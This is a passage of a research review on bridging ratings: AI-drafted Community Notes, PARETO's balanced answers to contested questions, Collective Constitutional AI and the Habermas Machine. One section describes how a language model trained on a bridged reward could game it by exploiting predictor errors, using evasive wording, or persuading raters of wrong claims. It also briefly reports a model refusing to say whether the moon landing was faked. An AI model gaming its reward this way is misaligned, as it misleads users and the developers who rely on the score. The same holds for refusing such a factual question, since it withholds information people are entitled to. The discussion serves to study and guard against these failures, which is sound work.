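Li and Bakker report that raters across the political spectrum gave the AI notes better ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. In their main model, the advantage disappears at a factor of about +0.55 and becomes a disadvantage further to the right. A good average across raters can therefore hide the fact that one side sees almost no improvement.

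Raters also ticked "note not needed" more often for AI notes than for human ones (36.6% versus 25.7% of critical ratings on the same posts). They often did this when the writer mistook a joke or an opinion for a factual claim. They marked AI and human notes as incorrect about equally often.

X has also tried written feedback. In Collaborative Notes, introduced in February 2026, a language model drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the model revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 19,146 note versions on 10,600 posts. The feedback made notes more helpful, especially when it challenged a draft's main claim. But collaborative notes reached helpful status less often than notes written only by people or only by AI, largely because too few people rated them.

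The 2025 warning about overloaded raters therefore looks justified, and the Community Writer deletes weak notes partly to save raters' time. The risk to human writers is harder to judge. Among posts with a helpful note in June 2026, 42% had no proposed human note. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI note, but it could also mean that some potential writers had stopped trying.

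### What optimization could do to the score

A predicted score becomes less reliable once a system starts to maximize it. Suppose 100 candidates all have a true score of 0.30, and the predictor's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest predicted score will be about 0.55 on average, because the candidate that receives it has a large positive error. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because the model tries many more responses and learns to repeat whatever the predictor overrates.

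The *Supernotes* survey may contain an example. De and colleagues used only notes with predicted scores above 0.40, but those notes averaged 0.32 when scored from participants' ratings. Selection from 100 candidates would produce a drop like this, but other causes are possible. The participants were paid volunteers rather than X's usual raters, and each note received only about five ratings from both sides combined.

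Bridging can give more weight to errors in predicting the smaller faction's approval. Suppose the larger faction supplies most of the training data, so predictions of its approval have a typical error of 5 percentage points, compared with 10 for the smaller faction. If the errors are independent, a score that weights the two factions equally has a typical error of 5.6 points. If the population is split 70 to 30, a score that weights every person equally has a typical error of 4.6 points, because it gives less weight to the poorly predicted faction. A language model trained on the bridging score could then earn rewards by writing text that the predictor wrongly predicts the smaller faction will like.

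The reward can also miss objections that depend on facts about raters that the predictor doesn't include. The predictor in *Supernotes* represents each rater only by a factor and an intercept. Two people with the same factor and intercept get the same prediction, even if one uses a wheelchair and objects to a remark about step-free access. Optimizing for the reward would not train the model to avoid that remark.

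Evasive wording can also raise the score. For example, raters on either side would find little to reject in "Rent caps have advantages and disadvantages." X's threshold stops notes that are merely bland, but the pairwise formula has no threshold, so an empty answer can beat two one-sided ones if every rater ranks it second. Developers can reduce this risk by including informative, balanced answers in the comparisons and by asking raters whether each response answers the question.

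Persuasion is harder to deal with, because raters may sincerely approve of a wrong answer. A capable model could find sources that seem to support almost any claim and present them in a neutral tone that both factions trust. The reward model would correctly predict the raters' approval, so better predictions wouldn't help. The developer needs a separate check on the facts. The Community Writer has one for posts with images or video, which compares the post with screenshots of the sources the draft note cites.

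There is little experimental evidence on any of this for bridged rewards. The closest result comes from Raj, who trained a language model on PRISM with and without adjusting the reward for each rater's use of the scale. The unadjusted reward collapsed once the model had moved a KL divergence of 1.0 from its starting point, but the adjusted reward did not. This suggests that differences between raters can affect how well a reward holds up under optimization, but the experiment did not test bridging.

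In Community Notes, people from different sides rate a note before the public sees it, no matter how a system wrote it, so a note that raters dislike should fail even if the predictor scored it highly. Most AI products lack this safeguard, and a chatbot's answer goes straight to the user. A developer who trains on a bridged reward therefore has to keep showing samples of the model's latest answers to a fresh panel and comparing each side's actual approval with the predicted approval. If predicted approval keeps rising while actual approval stalls on either side, the model has started to exploit the predictor's errors, and the developer should stop training and collect new labels.

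## Experiments with AI answers to contested questions

Training a model on a bridged reward makes sense only if contested questions have answers that opposing sides can both approve of. Stray and colleagues tested whether such answers exist with PARETO, the 2026 dataset behind their rule of maximum equal approval. They asked people to rate finished answers but did not train a model. Two older projects, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI and Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, trained models with input from people who disagreed, but collected and combined that input differently.

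### How PARETO measures approval

The study covers 20 issues that divide Americans, including abortion, gun control, carbon taxes and student debt. For each issue, the researchers wrote one question about the main disagreement, using wording close to that of existing polls. A participant's answer puts them on a side for that issue only, so the same person can be on the conservative side about guns and the liberal side about student debt.

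The prompts come from Reddit, because people often phrase questions to chatbots less neutrally than pollsters do. Each issue has ten prompts, ranging from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. One prompt asks why affirmative action isn't racist. The researchers couldn't find a neutral question about school vouchers, so they wrote one.

Each of the 200 prompts has eight answers of about 150 words, or 1,600 answers in total. Five are the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 also wrote the other three, which are an argument for each side and a balanced answer that condenses the two arguments. The balanced answer has a short opening, one paragraph for each side, and a closing that describes the trade-offs without choosing a side. The two middle paragraphs are equally long, and each side goes first for half the prompts.

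The 7,434 participants were US residents recruited online. Each gave a position on four randomly chosen issues and read one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated how much they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response" and "This AI response is fair", which produced 208,152 ratings. Only about 19 people read any one answer, so the main results average over all ten prompts on an issue. This gives about 186 readers for each type of answer on each issue, divided between the two sides.

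The main results use the statement about approval. "Strongly disagree" counts as 0, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5, "agree" as 0.75 and "strongly agree" as 1. A score of 0.68 is therefore an average strength of approval slightly below "agree", not the share of people who approved.

### Which answers both sides approved of

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it was on the Pareto frontier | Issues where it came closest to maximum equal approval |
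|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

On every issue, at least one type of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 with both sides on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, but scored lower on abortion and healthcare. A score of 0.60 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "agree", so the results on those two issues show only mild acceptance.

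The balanced answers averaged 0.68 with the conservative side and 0.69 with the liberal side, and came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. GPT-5.4's default answers scored 0.60 and 0.72, so changing the same model's instructions raised its score by 0.08 among conservatives and lowered it by 0.03 among liberals. A developer who wants answers like these may not need to train a model on bridged labels.

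A small gap between the sides is not enough. Grok's default answers had as small an average gap as the balanced answer, but both sides liked them less, and they reached the Pareto frontier on only one issue. Grok's gap also varied widely by issue. Its answers did better with liberals on abortion and universal basic income, and better with conservatives on deportation and taxing the wealthy. The other four models' default answers leaned liberal on average. All the models scored lower when the prompt was politically or emotionally charged, especially with their default answers.

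The averages in the table also roughly show how much the aggregation rule matters. On a panel split equally between liberals and conservatives, the balanced answer has the highest mean rating of the eight, so a simple mean would select it too. It keeps that lead until the panel is roughly 73% liberal, when GPT-5.4's default answer overtakes it, or roughly 78% conservative, when the conservative argument does.

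A majority vote between pairs of answers could give a very different result, because it counts a slight preference as a full vote. If everyone slightly prefers their own side's argument to the balanced answer, a panel that is 51% liberal will choose the liberal argument. PARETO can't show how often this would happen, because no participant rated two answers to the same prompt.

### What balance costs

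People gave the highest approval to answers that argued their own side's case. Approval of the balanced answer was about six points lower on each side, a relative drop of less than 10%. Stray and colleagues take this to suggest that people with strong views might still use a balanced model. Approval also correlated strongly with saying "I would use this AI to answer a question in the future", although saying so in a survey is weaker evidence than choosing the balanced model over one that agrees with you.

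Approval fell much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving police funding to social services. The researchers attribute these drops to participants' disapproval of including the other side at all, since every balanced answer gives the two sides equal space. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from others. The balanced answer also gives each side less than half the space of a one-sided answer, so readers saw less of their own side's case as well as some of the other side's. The length limit was the same for every issue, so it can't by itself explain why abortion stands out. But GPT-5.4 may have chosen weaker arguments for one side on some issues. An answer of the same length that presented only one side's condensed case would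 have helped separate these causes.

Agreement with "This AI response is fair" fell by no more than 2% on average when people read a balanced answer instead of one that argued for their side. People therefore seem to find a one-sided answer they agree with about as fair as a balanced one. A developer who asks raters from only one faction to label answers for fairness would learn little about whether the answers are balanced.

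### Complaints of false balance

Participants also explained in their own words what they liked or disliked, and the researchers used GPT models to identify and count common reasons. They counted an answer as disliked if a participant's average score across the seven statements was 0.25 or lower. By this measure, participants disliked balanced answers in 4% of readings, default answers in 7%, and one-sided answers in 14%.

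Among the disliked balanced answers, 10% drew complaints of false balance, meaning that the answer treated both sides as reasonable when the evidence or the harms were unequal. The figure for default answers was 6%. Only about 15 of the roughly 3,700 people who read a balanced answer made this complaint. The true number is probably higher, because the count leaves out anyone who had the same complaint but gave a middling score.

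Of the comments on disliked balanced answers, 45% complained that the answer was one-sided, compared with 49% for default answers. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Another 20% complained that the answer was unclear, twice the rate for default answers. People who liked the balanced answers often praised their neutrality, but only 3% mentioned their evidence, compared with 10% for default answers. The balanced answers fit two arguments into 150 words, which left little space for evidence.

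False balance is a long-standing objection to presenting every side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that a model can only approximate neutrality, because even moderate views are political positions and staying silent tends to favour the side that is already stronger. Presenting all reasonable views is one of the eight approximations they describe. It gives users a lot of information and treats the sides impartially, but it can make less credible views look equally valid, and someone still has to decide which views are reasonable.

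Stray and colleagues propose to decide this by counting people. If an answer has space for four positions, for example, any sufficiently like-minded group with at least a quarter of the population should have its position represented. This would keep fringe views out without asking a developer to judge the arguments. It would also admit a view with no good argument for it if enough people held it, which is what critics of false balance object to.

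They also consider the objection that equal approval treats powerful and powerless groups as if they were in the same position. They reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, and equal weight helps minorities. They add that opposing sides often disagree about which of them has more power. The first reply doesn't apply when the less powerful group is the larger one.

### More than one line of disagreement

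Because PARETO sets the sides separately for each issue, the researchers could check how well one liberal-conservative line describes people's positions. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in people's answers. The first direction separated liberal from conservative positions, but the second accounted for almost as much variation. Positions on labour unions and the death penalty were closer to the second direction than to the first. Most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers to their four questions.

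A developer who divided raters by party would therefore often put people on the wrong side of the issue they were rating. The second direction is similar to the second factor that Andreou and Sirivianos found in Community Notes, but the evidence for it is weaker. Each participant answered only 4 of the 20 questions, so 80% of the table of positions was empty, and the researchers did not test whether the second direction could predict answers they had hidden. Mixed answers are also common when a single liberal-conservative line strongly predicts people's positions. Someone with an independent 80% chance of taking the liberal side on each issue will still take the liberal side on some and the conservative side on others 59% of the time when answering four questions.

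People who took the conservative side on one issue were somewhat more likely to take it on each of the others.

### What PARETO leaves untested

PARETO tests whether answers with broad approval exist, which is one part of the case for bridging, but it does not test whether the Community Notes algorithm would find them. Fitting the one-factor model to the approval ratings would mean estimating about 18,000 numbers from 29,736 ratings, which is fewer than two ratings per number. Even the sparse Birdwatch pilot had more ratings per number, and the 2022 algorithm would have excluded every PARETO participant for having rated too few items. With data this sparse, participants' declared positions are a much better way to define the sides.

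The study leaves out purely factual disputes, as does the definition it tests. Stray and colleagues expect readers to reject misleading arguments from the other side, which would make answers that both sides approve of equally more accurate. They leave testing this to later work. Community Notes raters sometimes fail to agree even on facts anyone could check, which is some reason to doubt it.

All the participants lived in the United States, and they were mostly women and younger on average than the country's population. They read only short answers to single questions. A longer conversation would give a model more chances to favour one side or adapt to what the user seems to believe.

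### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, had already used a bridging rule in 2023 to help train a model, but they applied it to principles instead of answers. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, developers write a list of principles called a constitution. An AI model compares pairs of responses according to these principles, and its choices replace human labels about harmlessness.

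In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write such a list. They recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region and had some familiarity with generative AI. Participants voted on proposed rules in Polis and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and other unsuitable entries.

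Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, one nearly twice the size of the other. The researchers ranked each statement by the product of the two groups' agreement rates and kept those that scored at least 0.723. A statement could reach that score with about 85% agreement in both groups, or with unanimous agreement in one and about 72% in the other. A statement with unanimous agreement in the larger group and 50% in the smaller one would have failed with a product of 0.50, despite about 82% agreement overall.

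Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the researchers took the highest-ranked public statements until they also had 95. They did not base the exact cutoff on how much agreement a principle should have.

The product rule was meant to stop the larger group from deciding alone. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) overlooks this when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern. Its criticism does apply to smaller minorities within the two groups, because Polis could not give separate weight to a group it had not identified.

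Most statements were not very divisive. For the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. The rule removed some divisive ones, including one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare, so the constitution has no direct guidance on choosing between individual and collective interests. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

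They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. One used the public's 75 principles and the other used Anthropic's own. About half the ideas in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The two models scored nearly the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test. Human raters found the models about equally helpful, and the Anthropic model had a barely significant lead on harmlessness.

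When the researchers compared the models' answers with opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very liberal to very conservative, than the standard model's. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. But it was more likely to answer contested questions that evidence could settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

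These differences can't be attributed to bridging, because the experiment compared principles from the public with principles from a developer. A constitution chosen by simple majority from the same votes might have produced almost the same model, since most of the statements had broad support. The votes are public, so someone could build that constitution and train a third model on it.

### The Habermas Machine

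The Habermas Machine writes a new statement for a group whose members disagree. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

Participants, usually in groups of five, each privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model wrote many candidate statements from these opinions, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings in a simulated election designed so that near-identical statements would not split the vote. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticized the winner, and the system used their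 criticisms to revise it.

In one experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and asked one member of each to act as mediator, with a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but people still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. In other groups, participants chose the revised statement over the original between 64% and 68% of the time.

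Groups became less divided after using the machine, while groups that only exchanged opinions did not. A group's agreement score was the gap between the shares of members who agreed and disagreed with a position, so a split of 80% to 20% scored 60 points. This measures whether members converged but not whether they reached a compromise, and support for the majority's position in fact rose.

The evidence on how well the statements represent minority views is mixed. An analysis of the text found that the revised statements incorporated criticisms from the minority. But 155 outside judges compared the machine's initial statements with those of the human mediators and rated the machine's as better at capturing the majority view. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view.

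The machine combines individual rankings without dividing people into factions. It gives no extra weight to agreement between people who usually disagree, so its voting rule can override a minority, which Chooi and colleagues object to. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a 2022 predecessor that tried other rules, from weighting everyone's preferences equally to counting only the most dissatisfied participant. This last option applies the minimum rule to individuals instead of groups, so it protects even a single dissenter.

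According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not want discussion steered towards consensus. This objection also applies to a bridged reward if it trains a model to play down a dispute that the user wants to understand. It applies less to PARETO's balanced answers, which present both arguments and leave the disagreement unresolved.

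The Habermas Machine still requires people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating the deliberation to AI representatives. This would save participants time, but any agreement would depend on how well the representatives predict what people would accept.

### Majority and bridged training compared

None of these three projects trained one model on majority labels and another on bridged labels from the same raters. The table shows what each project compared instead.

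| Project | What people judged | How the researchers combined the judgments | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARETO | AI answers | Average approval on each side, then maximum equal approval | Eight types of finished answer |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Principles for an AI model | Product of agreement in two opinion groups | Models trained on public and developer-written principles |
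| Habermas Machine | Statements written for their group | A ranked vote in which each person counts equally | Statements by the machine and by human mediators |

A direct test would start by having raters from both sides each judge the same answers. The developer would combine their judgments once by majority vote and once by a bridging rule, train a reward model on each set of labels, and use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model. Everything else would stay fixed, as it did when Huang and colleagues trained their two models. A new panel from both sides would then rate the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote them.

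The choice of prompts could decide the result. If both rules favour the same answers, the two models will learn nearly the same behaviour, and comparing them will reveal little about bridging. PARETO's averages suggest that this could easily happen on an evenly divided panel whose members score each answer separately. The test needs many cases where majority and bridged labels differ, such as direct choices between a balanced answer and one that argues for the larger side. It should also include a third model trained on the plain average of the two sides' approval. Otherwise, a benefit of recruiting equal numbers on each side could be mistaken for a benefit of the bridging rule.
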